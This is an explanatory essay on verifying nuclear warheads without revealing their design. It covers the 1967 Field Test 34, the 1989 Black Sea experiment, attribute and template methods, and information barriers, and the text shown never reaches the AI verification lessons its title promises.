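# Verifying Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Their Design, and What It Teaches AI Verification

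## Why an inspector cannot simply look at a warhead

Nuclear warhead verification means checking that the objects a state declares to be warheads really are warheads, and that the state stores or dismantles them as it promised. A warhead is the explosive part of a nuclear weapon, which a missile or aircraft carries to its target. Weapons laboratories have worked on verification since the 1960s. Most of the difficulty comes from secrecy. The surest way to check a warhead would be to take it apart in front of the inspector, but states that own warheads refuse to let foreigners see how they are built.

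In a warhead inspection, the host is the state that owns the item and wants to keep its design secret, and the inspector is the party that wants evidence that the host's declaration is true. A treaty accountable item is an object that an agreement opens to inspection. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) describes the inspector's concern that the host might dismantle a mock object and keep the real warhead at a secret location. Such a mock object is called a hoax, and ruling it out is called warhead confirmation (many authors write "warhead authentication").

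The aims of verifying a warhead and keeping its design secret partly conflict. An honest host wants the inspector to believe its declaration, which is of little use otherwise. But every extra measurement that would help convince the inspector may also reveal something about the design. The treaties between the United States and Russia largely avoided this problem by counting missiles and bombers, which are big and hard to hide, as a proxy for the warheads they carry.

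### What a warhead contains and what it gives off

Nuclear weapons have no single blueprint (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*), but their main components are common knowledge. A warhead contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium with a greatly raised share of the isotope uranium-235), high explosive that compresses this material to set off the nuclear reaction, and a casing with electronics. Many modern warheads also have a second stage that contains fusion fuel.

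Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, and the host cannot switch this off. When their nuclei decay, they emit gamma rays, a very energetic form of light, at energies set by the structure of each kind of nucleus. A good detector measures these energies and produces a spectrum, a graph whose sharp peaks let a physicist identify the isotopes present. Plutonium also emits neutrons, mainly because one of its isotopes, plutonium-240, sometimes splits on its own. In *Detecting nuclear warheads*, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated that simple counters could detect an ordinary, unshielded warhead from tens of metres away.

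The spectrum that identifies a warhead's isotopes also contains information about its design. The height of a peak depends on how fast the isotope decays, how much of it there is, what fraction of the rays escape from the material itself, what fraction of those get through the surrounding layers, and the detector's efficiency and position. The inspector knows the decay rates from textbooks and the detector's properties from calibration, so the remaining unknowns are the design details: the mass, the shape and the surrounding layers. One peak is not enough to separate these. But a single isotope often emits at many energies, and matter stops low-energy rays more readily than high-energy ones, so the relative heights of the peaks constrain what lies between the source and the detector. An analyst can build a model of a warhead, calculate its spectrum, and adjust the model until the calculated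 spectrum matches the measured one.

Fichtlscherer and colleagues mention the fear that sharing warhead design information could weaken deterrence. An adversary that knows how a warhead is built may find ways to defeat it, or learn how far its own designs lag behind. States also fear that design details could help a state without nuclear weapons to build them. In Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to help any state without nuclear weapons to make them, and in Article II the states without such weapons undertake not to seek or accept that help. Fichtlscherer and colleagues report that many argue these articles prohibit disclosing a warhead's composition to inspectors. The argument is strongest for inspectors from states without nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia both know how to build warheads, so secrecy between them rests more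 on each side's classification rules and on military caution.

In 1967, the United States tried to measure how much a host must reveal before an inspector can tell a warhead from a hoax. It ran the test on its own weapons, with its own officers playing the inspectors.

### Field Test 34

In the mid-1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000, with both sides destroying nuclear weapons to obtain the material. Before letting Soviet inspectors watch the destruction, the United States wanted to know what they would learn, and it gave Project CLOUD GAP the job of finding out. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had run the project jointly since 1963 to test possible arms control measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The results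 are in the agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a secret report that the government later released with deletions.

Field Test 34 ran from June to October 1967 at four working plants of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then built American warheads. The organisers presented 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 hoaxes, in four identical batches of 18. The hoaxes were training weapons and conventional munitions that the plants had altered to look like nuclear weapons and loaded with some fissile material. Three of the four types of hoax were meant to fail at successively closer levels of inspection, and the fourth was meant to pass them all. Nearly all of the 26 inspectors were serving officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They toured the plants, examined the weapons, watched the explosives being burned and the other parts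 being disposed of, and followed the uranium and plutonium into the laboratory, but they did not see the weapons being taken apart. Classification specialists accompanied them and noted every secret that came into view.

The main thing the organisers varied was access. At each level the inspectors could do everything allowed at the level before, and something more.

| Access level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Classified items exposed in the whole exercise | Correct calls, all weapons | Real weapons called real | Hoaxes called fake |
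|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 34 | 48% | 85% | 3% |
| A2 | Look through opened access doors; use a Geiger counter | 41 | 68% | 90% | 40% |
| A3 | Take photographs; use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 60 | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| A4 | Study X-ray plates | 112 | 80% | 95% | 62% |

Ten of the 18 objects in each batch were real, so an inspector who answered "real" every time would have scored 56%, more than the 48% that inspectors scored at the lowest level. The rules also favored that answer, because inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it. Looking at the outside of a weapon therefore gave inspectors almost no information about whether it was a hoax, and the few doubts they voiced were mostly about genuine weapons.

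At the top level they did much better, but no team sorted a whole batch correctly at any level. One type of hoax was supposed to be undetectable, so the designers expected inspectors to catch 75% of the hoaxes at A4. They caught 62%. Soviet inspectors would also have had less knowledge to work from than these inspectors, who were Americans judging American weapons after ten days of training that included a refresher on American designs.

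In the last step of the examination of the weapons alone, X-ray plates raised the number of exposed secrets from 6 to 58 but correct calls only from 75% to 80%. *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memorandum from U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff to the commissioners, concluded from what the staff had watched that the plates gave away a great deal of design information and still did not assure anyone that the weapons were real. The staff doubted that anything short of firing a weapon could give positive assurance, and did not think firing one was a sensible technique.

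The total of 112 includes secrets that turned up at more than one stage, and the number of distinct items rose only from 33 to 60. The counts also don't reflect that some secrets matter more than others. After the test, the organisers asked a group of anonymous weapons experts to score the information by its value to a foreign state. The average score was about 9 for what the outside of a weapon shows, 97 for the X-ray level, and 445 for full access to the disassembly, which nobody had tried in the field. Test teams, working on paper, got every weapon right only at that last level. Even then, some members were only 99% convinced that the weapons would give their full yield.

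The experts ranked the location of radioactive material inside a weapon as the least valuable thing an inspector could learn, apparently because they assumed foreign observers already knew it. But the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff wrote that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed "extremely sensitive weapon design information". If American specialists could not agree on how much a Geiger counter reveals, a host has good reason to be cautious about any measurement it has not thought through in advance.

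The test partly exaggerated the leakage, because nobody had tried to hide anything. Many of the secrets came from tools and shipping containers in plants built to make weapons, and one came from a tiny sample of material that a team picked up in a work area. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built facility, with masked weapons and blended materials, would cut the number of exposed items at the lowest access level from 34 to 1. But the agency expected inspectors at that level to have very little confidence in their findings. At the highest level, the same facility would still expose 59 items, nearly all of them through the X-ray plates. Better precautions can prevent accidental leaks, but inspectors would still need to see some secrets to be convinced.

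The Commission's staff noted that the government had already decided it did not matter whether real weapons were destroyed, as long as the promised amounts of uranium and plutonium reached peaceful uses. On this view, inspectors could ignore the weapons and check the metal that came out at the end. The test included these checks too, and the result was no better. The laboratories belonged to the host, and in 187 of the 504 analyses the plant staff secretly altered an instrument or substituted a material so that the sample seemed richer or less pure than it was. The inspectors caught 7 of these 187 deceptions.

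That is about 4%, which the agency called a substantial risk for the evader. If each altered analysis carried an independent 4% chance of discovery, a host that altered twenty would face slightly more than even odds of being caught at least once. However, most of the detections came from equipment breakdowns or careless remarks by laboratory staff, and the organisers fixed these problems as they went along. The last team consisted of three scientists from the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge plant, all specialists in the analyses concerned. They faced 12 altered analyses and noticed none. The agency concluded that inspectors must have complete control over the laboratory equipment. This is difficult when the object under test is a warhead instead of a metal sample, because a host will not let a foreign instrument that it does not control record data without restriction.

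### The Black Sea experiment

Twenty-two years later, a host did allow almost exactly that. By the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating cuts in strategic weapons, and sea-launched cruise missiles had become an obstacle. The nuclear and conventional versions often look the same from outside. The Soviet Union wanted limits on the nuclear ones, but the United States, which was ahead in these weapons, replied that nobody could verify such limits. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, decided to try verification on a real ship.

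On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed missile in one of its sixteen launch tubes. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls seven experiments with different detectors. His team of five American scientists placed a high-resolution germanium detector on the launch tube, directly above the warhead. The Soviet hosts allowed ten minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce the limit. The Americans collected about 24 minutes of data by adding set-up and calibration periods before the official count began.

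Soviet teams tried to detect the warhead from further away. The most successful used neutron detectors on helicopters, part of a system called Sovietnik (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009, *The Black Sea Experiment*). The system detected the plutonium from about 70 metres as the helicopters flew past, but could not identify the type of warhead. A large gamma detector on a ship alongside could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel, and another on shore was too far away to detect it.

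The American spectrum was much more detailed. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, found clear peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimated that the same equipment could have identified these isotopes from about four metres. They also found traces of uranium-232, which does not occur in nature and forms in reactors. From this they inferred that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. The measurement was meant only to establish that a warhead was there, but it also revealed something about the Soviet production system that nobody had declared or intended to show.

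The American team thought the spectrum did not give away the warhead's design, because a short measurement from one or a few positions holds too little data for anyone to work out a design from scratch. Cliff and colleagues report that most analysts agree, but the Russian weapons laboratories did not. The best reason to take their objection seriously comes from Cochran himself. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American warheads, started from a library of American designs and looked for the parameters that best fitted the Soviet spectrum. Cochran heard that they had reached a conclusion about the warhead's general type, which he considered harmless to Soviet security. Even if he was right, what a spectrum reveals depends on what the reader already knows, and the host can only guess at that. The host also cannot take the data back. According to Fichtlscherer and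 colleagues, the publications that followed the experiment are probably still the most precise public knowledge about the construction of a real nuclear weapon.

The experiment was also easier than a treaty inspection would be. The Soviet Navy told the Americans where the warhead was, and the detector confirmed that fissile material was there. A fake warhead containing the right materials would have produced peaks at the same energies, and the scientists had no genuine warhead of the same type for comparison. Fetter and colleagues acknowledged that a host could also hide a warhead by shielding it or by moving it to a part of the ship closed to inspection, though they thought further checks could expose shielding in the launch tubes.

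No second visit followed. The first had needed an order from Gorbachev himself, over what Cochran describes as the strenuous objections of Yuli Khariton, who headed one of the two main Soviet weapons laboratories. Cochran (1989) complained a few months afterwards that the American government had also opposed the experiment, although it had agreed in 1987 to joint work on verifying these missiles. The government did not want to set a precedent that might bring Soviet scientists aboard an American warship, and the US Navy objected to any measure that would reveal which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. In the *Slava* measurement, nothing filtered the detector's data before the visitors saw it, whereas the information barriers of later years show the inspector only an agreed result. A state that accepted this once, for one warhead that it had picked itself, would have had to accept it again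 for every type in its arsenal and let the other side keep the spectra.

The negotiators left sea-launched cruise missiles out of the main treaty and settled for a declared ceiling of 880 on each side. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons, including these missiles, from their surface ships. Both sides did so over the next two years or so without checking each other's warheads.

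## Attributes and templates: two definitions of a genuine warhead

To check the warheads that left the ships in the early 1990s, either side would have needed a definition of a warhead that an instrument could test. Weapons laboratories have developed two. An attribute test measures a single item and checks whether it has properties the parties agreed on in advance, such as plutonium mass above a threshold. A template test compares the item's radiation with the recorded signature of a reference warhead, which the parties accept as genuine on other grounds.

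*On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) explains that the two tests require the parties to negotiate different things. For an attribute test, they must agree on a list of properties, a range of acceptable values for each, and a rule for turning the results into a verdict. For a template test, they need to agree only on how closely two measurements must match, but somebody has to store the reference data between inspections and show that nobody has altered it. Both tests can use the same detectors and even the same spectra, and both need an information barrier so that the inspector sees only a pass or a fail.

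### From gamma rays and neutrons to a plutonium mass

Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compares the attribute approach to the saying that whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck. A useful attribute must distinguish warheads from at least some other objects and be measurable in a reasonable time. Negotiators must be able to discuss it without revealing a secret, and measuring it should expose as little other information as possible. Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, dropped one candidate attribute, the presence of an alloying metal, because its detectors could not reliably find the metal in samples known to contain it.

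Most attribute work has dealt with plutonium, which is easier to measure than uranium. One attribute is the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. Plutonium made for weapons has a low ratio, and Johnson puts the ratio for ordinary reactor plutonium at about 0.25. A gamma spectrum gives the ratio because the number of counts in a peak, C, is the product of five quantities:

C = N × λ × b × T × ε

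Here N is the number of atoms of the isotope, λ is its decay rate, b is the share of decays that produce this gamma ray, T is the fraction of rays that escape the item and its container, and ε is the detector's efficiency. T is a problem because it depends on the secret design.

Fortunately both isotopes emit gamma rays at almost the same energy. Plutonium-240 has a peak at 642.4 kiloelectronvolts (keV, the usual unit of gamma-ray energy), and plutonium-239 has peaks at 640.0 and 645.9. Rays so close in energy pass through matter almost equally well, so T and ε nearly cancel when an analyst divides one peak by another:

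N₂₄₀ / N₂₃₉ = (C₂₄₀ / C₂₃₉) × (λ₂₃₉ × b₂₃₉) / (λ₂₄₀ × b₂₄₀)

These peaks overlap with each other and with one from americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. Separating them takes a high-purity germanium detector and software that fits the whole group at once. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) tested the method on a small plutonium sample. Two millimetres of lead hid the plutonium peaks below about 170 keV, but the peaks near 640 keV remained visible. About 2.4 millimetres of plutonium stops half of the rays near 640 keV, so the measured ratio describes the outer layer of the metal. It holds for the whole piece only if the isotopes are evenly mixed.

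An instrument estimates the plutonium's mass from the neutrons it emits. Each gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,020 neutrons a second as its nuclei split on their own, with each split releasing a little over two on average. Dividing the total neutron count by this rate would overestimate the mass, because two other processes add neutrons. Some neutrons split plutonium-239 nuclei, which release more neutrons. If the material contains oxygen, alpha particles from the plutonium also knock neutrons out of the oxygen one at a time.

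A neutron multiplicity counter separates these processes by timing. Helium-3 tubes surround the container, inside polyethylene that slows the neutrons so that the tubes can catch them. When a tube catches a neutron, the electronics open a window of 32 to 64 millionths of a second and count what else arrives. They also open windows at random moments to measure how many neutrons arrive together by chance, and subtract those. This gives three rates, for single neutrons, pairs and triples. These rates are enough to solve three equations for three unknowns: the rate of spontaneous splitting, the amount of multiplication in the plutonium, and the rate of single neutrons from alpha particles.

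Suppose, with invented numbers, that the solution is 61,200 neutrons a second from spontaneous splitting. Dividing by 1,020 gives 60 grams of plutonium-240. If the gamma measurement gave a ratio of 0.06, the item also holds about 1,000 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of roughly 1,060 grams. The inspector would see only that the mass is above the agreed threshold.

An inspector can calibrate such a counter without a warhead by using californium-252, which emits neutrons very similar to those from plutonium. Göttsche and Kirchner found in simulations that the detector's efficiency for the two differed by only 3.3%. Containers are a bigger problem. In the same simulations, one type of storage container raised the count rate by a third because it slowed the neutrons before they reached the detector.

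Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, tried to do without the neutron counter. Its Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) ran on a battery and used a single germanium detector. Sandia tested it in 1999 at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. TRADS estimated a minimum mass from gamma rays alone, assuming that the plutonium does not absorb its own radiation. That assumption is badly wrong for a large piece of metal. For a ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239, TRADS estimated 290 grams. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, accepts that the threshold might have to be far below the real mass. A low threshold lets genuine items pass, but it also admits much smaller pieces of plutonium.

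### The Los Alamos demonstration

In the late 1990s the United States was helping Russia build a storage facility at Mayak for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. Russia classified the plutonium's isotopic composition and mass. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, American laboratories therefore put the detectors, the computers and the plutonium behind an information barrier. On 16 August 2000 they demonstrated the system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos by measuring a real pit, the plutonium core of a weapon.

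The system tested six attributes. Bukharin, in *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material*, and Johnson describe the rules.

| Attribute | What the instruments measured | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Gamma peaks near 345, 646 and 659 keV | Peaks at least five standard deviations above background |
| Weapon-grade isotopes | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 |
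| Enough plutonium | Neutron multiplicity and isotopic ratio | More than 500 grams |
| No oxide | Excess single neutrons, and an 871 keV gamma peak linked to oxygen | Evidence of oxide below the agreed limits |
| Old plutonium | Ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 | Separated before 1 January 1997 |
| Symmetry | Counts in eight banks of neutron detectors around the item | Every bank within 15% of the average of all eight |

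Some of these rules were based more on politics than physics. The age limit came from an agreement between the two countries that kept all plutonium made since the start of 1997 out of weapons. The mass threshold matched a figure that the United States had already declassified as a lower bound for its own plutonium pits. The isotopic limit avoided Russia's definition of weapon-grade plutonium, which was secret. Johnson notes that the short counting time could shift the measured ratio by perhaps 10%. This did no harm because the limit of 0.1 is far from both the American weapon-grade value and the reactor value.

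The oxide rule was harder to design. No radiation measurement proves directly that plutonium of unknown shape is metal, so the designers tested for the absence of oxide instead. They set the limits by measuring samples of metal and oxide. They could not calculate the limits from theory because moisture and impurities change the number of single neutrons, and nitrogen can produce the same gamma peak as oxygen.

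Before measuring the secret pit, the hosts ran two unclassified samples in an open mode. One was a lopsided stack of plutonium plates with too much plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The pit then passed in secure mode, and the Russians picked the oxide for a repeat measurement, also in secure mode. This showed the visitors that the machine could reject an object. The demonstration achieved its main purpose, which was to show that a host could let foreigners watch a measurement of a secret component and keep the data hidden. It gave much less evidence about how hard the six tests are to fool, because nobody had designed either sample to pass as a pit.

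Nobody used the system at Mayak. Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had already converted into unclassified forms. Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that an inspector can no longer tell from these forms whether the plutonium was once in a warhead.

The six attributes had a wider influence. In 2011 the Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, part of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, completed its own system for plutonium components, with six attributes and an information barrier. Yan, who works at the institute, and Glaser describe it as similar in function to the Los Alamos system. The Chinese designers added equipment that automatically adjusts the item's position and a second symmetry test using gamma rays. Russian scientists had meanwhile built a three-attribute system, AVNG, for a joint project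 with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Three weapon states have therefore built equipment around much the same definition, but Yan and Glaser found no consensus on thresholds even for the basic attributes, and no broad agreement that geometry should be an attribute at all.

### Templates at Brookhaven, Pantex and Oak Ridge

In practice, templates are older than attributes. Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed its Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) in 1988. CIVET recorded a detailed gamma spectrum with a germanium detector and processed it in a computer with no permanent memory, so no secret data would remain after an inspection.

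Staff at Pantex wanted a fast way to recognise a component in a closed container for their own purposes. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) reports that since 1994 the plant had used a Sandia instrument with a cheap, low-resolution sodium iodide detector to confirm which type of pit a container held. Sandia turned this into an arms control demonstrator, the Radiation Inspection System, and tried it at Los Alamos and Pantex in 1997. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) summarises a demonstration at Pantex of the Radiation Inspection System, CIVET and a third system from Oak Ridge. Different types of weapon and component had clearly distinguishable signatures, but it was very difficult to tell apart two items of the same type. A template test by itself would therefore not stop a host from presenting the same warhead twice.

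The Sandia demonstrator had no real information barrier, and it ran on a laptop that an inspector could not easily examine. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) succeeded it in 2001. To make a template, TRIS first measures the background radiation with a tungsten shield in front of the detector, and checks its energy scale against known peaks from a little thorium inside the instrument. It then measures the item, subtracts the background, and adds up the counts in each of a few broad energy ranges. These totals are the template, which TRIS signs digitally so that any later change can be detected. The designers' paper lists 17 ranges, while Seager's later table lists 16, with two ranges merged into one entry.

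When the host presents another item of the declared type, TRIS measures it in the same way and calculates a single score, the reduced chi-square:

χ²ᵣ = (1/n) × Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Nᵢ is the new count in range i, Tᵢ is the template's count, σᵢ is the expected difference between genuine items, and n is roughly the number of ranges. If the items differ only as much as expected, the score is around 1. TRIS confirms the item if the score is below 4.

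The term σᵢ includes the random scatter of the counts and an allowance for ordinary differences between items of one type. Seager's table sets the allowance at 1% for the range around the main uranium-235 peak, at 20% for a range that contains americium-241, which grows with age, and at 30% for one that contains uranium-232, which varies between batches. It leaves two troublesome ranges out of the comparison. These choices let an old pit match a template from a younger one, but a hoax can also differ from the template by the same amounts and still match.

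Gamma rays are of little use for many uranium components, because the strongest rays from uranium-235 have low energies and other materials block them easily. Oak Ridge therefore developed an active system, the Nuclear Materials Identification System (NMIS). It exposes the item to neutrons from a small californium-252 source, splitting some of the uranium nuclei, and records the timing of the resulting neutrons and gamma rays relative to the source's emissions. The timing pattern depends on the material and its arrangement. Bukharin reports that NMIS could detect a change of about 4% in the amount of fissile material, and Yan and Glaser report that it distinguished 16 types of weapon and component in a blind experiment.

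In August 1997 a US defence agency ran a blind test that came closer to an inspection. The Oak Ridge team first recorded signatures of six plutonium components. It then received five containers, each with a declared type, and all five declarations were false. Four containers held a different component from the one declared, and the fifth held only a neutron source. The team identified all five correctly. However, the test only swapped ready-made objects and included no hoaxes built to match a signature.

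The longest record comes from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that handles uranium weapon components. *Field Use of NMIS at Oak Ridge* (Mihalczo, Mattingly and colleagues, 1999) describes checks in 1993 for enriched uranium in training versions of a weapon that had been returned from military bases. Operators made 512 ten-minute checks without a false alarm. The trainers were easy to distinguish from the real weapon, because some of their signatures differed by a factor of more than 100, but the system also detected ten trainer parts whose depleted uranium was 4.5% too light. From 1997, the plant also used NMIS to confirm real components in storage. Operators divided each signature by that of a calibration item and displayed the ratio, so that a match appeared as a flat line near 1 and the design stayed hidden.

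Staff at Y-12 could open their calibration container to check what was inside, but a foreign inspector would need some other reason to trust a reference warhead, because the inspector could not open it.

### Two invented hoaxes

Suppose a host declares that a container holds a pit, but it actually holds a plain piece of surplus plutonium metal that was never part of a weapon. The metal passes all six of the Los Alamos tests. It came from the military stockpile, so its isotopic ratio is 0.06 and it dates from before 1997. It weighs 1,060 grams and sits in the middle of the container, where all eight detector banks count about the same number of neutrons.

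Now the inspector has a template from a genuine pit of the declared type, simplified here to four energy ranges and 10,000 total counts.

| Energy range | Template | Another genuine pit | Hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5,000 | 5,060 | 5,400 |
| Second | 3,000 | 2,950 | 2,900 |
| Third | 1,500 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| Highest | 500 | 510 | 400 |
| Sum of (N − T)² / T | | 2 | 82 |

The plain metal has less material around it than the pit, so more of its low-energy rays escape and the lowest range has too many counts. If chance were the only source of variation, a limit of about 16 would wrongly reject one genuine pit in 1,000. The second pit passes easily and the hoax fails.

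In the second case the host has 51 such pieces of metal and offers one as the reference item, so the last column of the table becomes the template. The other 50 pieces score around 3 against it and all pass. The attribute tests would not expose the reference item, because it passes those too. The genuine pit from the table would score 77 against this template and fail, but the host has no reason to present it. The equipment works correctly, and the false assurance comes entirely from the reference item. An inspector would therefore want to choose that item, for instance from a missile on duty, rather than accept it from the host.

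### Why the laboratories moved towards attributes

Before 1999, templates were the leading candidates in Russian and American work on confirming warheads. The laboratories then shifted most of their effort to attributes, even though Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat.

Attributes are easier to cheat than templates because their agreed ranges have to be wide. Warhead designs differ, and a range wide enough for all of them also lets in things that are not warheads. The parties cannot narrow the range without revealing the design. Kane and colleagues distrusted attributes for this reason, and called it a "naive hope" that unclassified measurements alone could separate weapons from hoaxes. Some of the most telling properties cannot be attributes at all. For example, a narrow detector that moves along a weapon can measure where its parts begin and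 end. The result can go into a template that nobody reads, but no host would negotiate over acceptable dimensions.

Gamma templates reveal little about an item's deep interior. *Low-resolution Gamma-ray Spectrometry for an Information Barrier Based on the Template-Matching Approach* (Glaser and Göttsche, 2016) notes that such measurements are most sensitive to the isotopes near the item's surface. An inspector concerned about the interior would therefore need neutron measurements as well.

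A template covers one type of warhead, so templates are efficient when the host presents many items of a few types. A single attribute test can cover many types, which suits a more varied arsenal. However, it cannot show which type it has measured, so it cannot confirm that the host dismantled the model it promised to.

The two approaches also have different equipment requirements. An attribute system has to measure absolute values accurately, but an inspector can check it in the open with ordinary plutonium samples, as the Russians saw at Los Alamos. A template system only has to produce repeatable measurements, since an error that affects both measurements equally does not matter. But the measurement conditions have to stay the same. Y-12 needed three sets of calibration signatures for one component because the plant kept it in three kinds of container.

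Uranium is difficult to verify with either approach, especially with attributes. The method used for plutonium fails because the useful gamma peaks of uranium-235 and uranium-238, at 186 and 1,001 keV, are too far apart for the unknown absorption to cancel. Bukharin wrote that as of 2001 nobody had a usable attribute for highly enriched uranium that a detector could measure directly without an outside radiation source. Researchers looked for uranium-232, the contaminant that revealed Soviet production methods on the *Slava*. All highly enriched uranium from the American diffusion plants contains traces of it. But Russia made much of its uranium in centrifuges, some of which may never have handled contaminated material, so a genuine Russian component might fail the test. Later American designs add attributes for uranium and explosives and use outside neutron sources. Göttsche and Kirchner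 judged in 2014 that these methods were at an early stage, partly because calibrating them may require samples that resemble the warhead. A template avoids this calibration problem because it doesn't require measuring absolute mass or enrichment, but the item must still give off a strong enough signal.

On most of these points templates do at least as well. Bukharin explains the shift to attributes mainly by what the two governments could agree on quickly. The Mayak store needed a method soon, and it would hold plutonium components, for which attributes work best. A template is a secret record of a real weapon that must be stored between inspections, and American experts could not agree on how to protect it or how to make a trustworthy one. The plan to involve the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors come from many countries, made any stored secret even less welcome. None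 of this made attributes a better way to recognise a warhead. Bukharin expected templates to return once inspectors had to follow whole warheads through dismantlement. Kane and colleagues proposed using both, with quick attribute checks on some items and template comparisons to settle doubtful cases.

*Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of TRIS that performs the same template comparison with modern electronics in enclosures that are easier to X-ray.

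*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme meant to make the stored secret less of a problem. The host measures a warhead in private, sorts the counts into 12 energy ranges, and punches the 12 numbers into a paper card, along with some arbitrary padding. The inspector does not see the holes, but a machine reads the card and displays its hash, which the inspector writes down. The hash is a long code that changes completely if anyone alters a single hole, and nobody can work out the numbers from it. The parties then test the card against a reference warhead that the inspector has chosen. If the two match, the host must produce a card with the same hash at every later inspection.

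The host can also lay a mask with a few holes over the card, so that the inspector sees only part of the template. This isn't possible with a template in a computer file that is encrypted and signed as a whole. One mask might show that the counts in certain ranges stay below a limit, which would support an attribute such as a bound on the plutonium mass. Another might uncover the range that contains the instrument's calibration peak, which would make it harder for the host to disturb the calibration with a hidden source. If relations improved, the parties could agree on a mask with more holes and keep the same card.

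Glaser and colleagues measured a solid plutonium ball 100 times against a card made from the same ball, and it passed every time. This is good evidence that genuine items would pass, but not that hoaxes would fail. Inspectors must also still trust the machine that reads the card and takes the measurement. At Los Alamos in 2000, the Russian visitors saw a display indicate that a secret object had passed, but they could not check whether the equipment behind it was rigged. According to Glaser and colleagues, nobody had authenticated an information barrier in the twenty years since.

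## Information barriers: measuring in secret and showing only pass or fail

An information barrier combines hardware, software and written procedures. One such barrier hid the pit's data from the Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000. Ten months later, *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) specified two working systems for the Mayak store, in enough detail for a reader to follow a single measurement through the machine.

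### From the container to the light

The host's staff place a closed container in the detector cavity, and an operator starts the measurement with one of a few switches. These switches are the only way to give the machine instructions. Their signals pass through an input data barrier, a circuit without software that transmits only that a switch has closed and lets nothing back out.

A neutron counter and a germanium detector send their signals through shielded cables into a shielded cabinet, where two analysers calculate the plutonium's mass and isotopic ratio. Both numbers are secret. The analysers pass them to a third computer, the computational block, which compares each number with its agreed threshold and sends out only a yes or a no. These answers pass through an output data barrier, a circuit without software, and switch on a green or red light for each attribute. Another light shows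 that the measurement is complete, and a final one shows that an error has occurred, but not which error.

The measurement runs for a fixed time because a machine that stopped as soon as it had enough counts would stop sooner for a stronger source, so its running time would hint at the source's strength. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) lists this among the leaks a host should look for.

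A separate circuit, the security watchdog, controls the power supply using simple relays, with no chips or software. It cuts the power if someone opens a cabinet door, if a sensor detects tampering, if the electrical grounding fails, or if a secret item enters the cavity when it should not. The computers start from read-only memory and hold measurement data only in memory that needs power, so cutting the power erases it. Sensors in the cavity treat any container as secret unless it has a special shape reserved for unclassified samples. After a shutdown, the watchdog restores power only when one of these containers is in place.

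MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues required that no single failure release a secret. If the output data barrier failed, for example, it would still receive only yes-or-no signals. Written procedures cover what the circuits cannot, such as who may open a cabinet, how the parties record the opening, and how they reseal the cabinet.

### Who handles the machine last

These precautions protect the host well but do much less for the inspector. In *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, MacArthur, Langner and other American and Russian designers concede that the lights' simplicity, which keeps them from revealing a secret, also keeps them from inspiring much confidence.

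Before a measurement, the host has to certify the equipment, that is, become confident that it is safe near a warhead and leaks nothing. The host's specialists check it for radio emissions, sounds and stray signals on cables. The inspector has to authenticate the same equipment, that is, become confident that it reports truthfully. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both jobs call for nearly the same design, which is simple, modular, fully documented and free of components that only one side understands.

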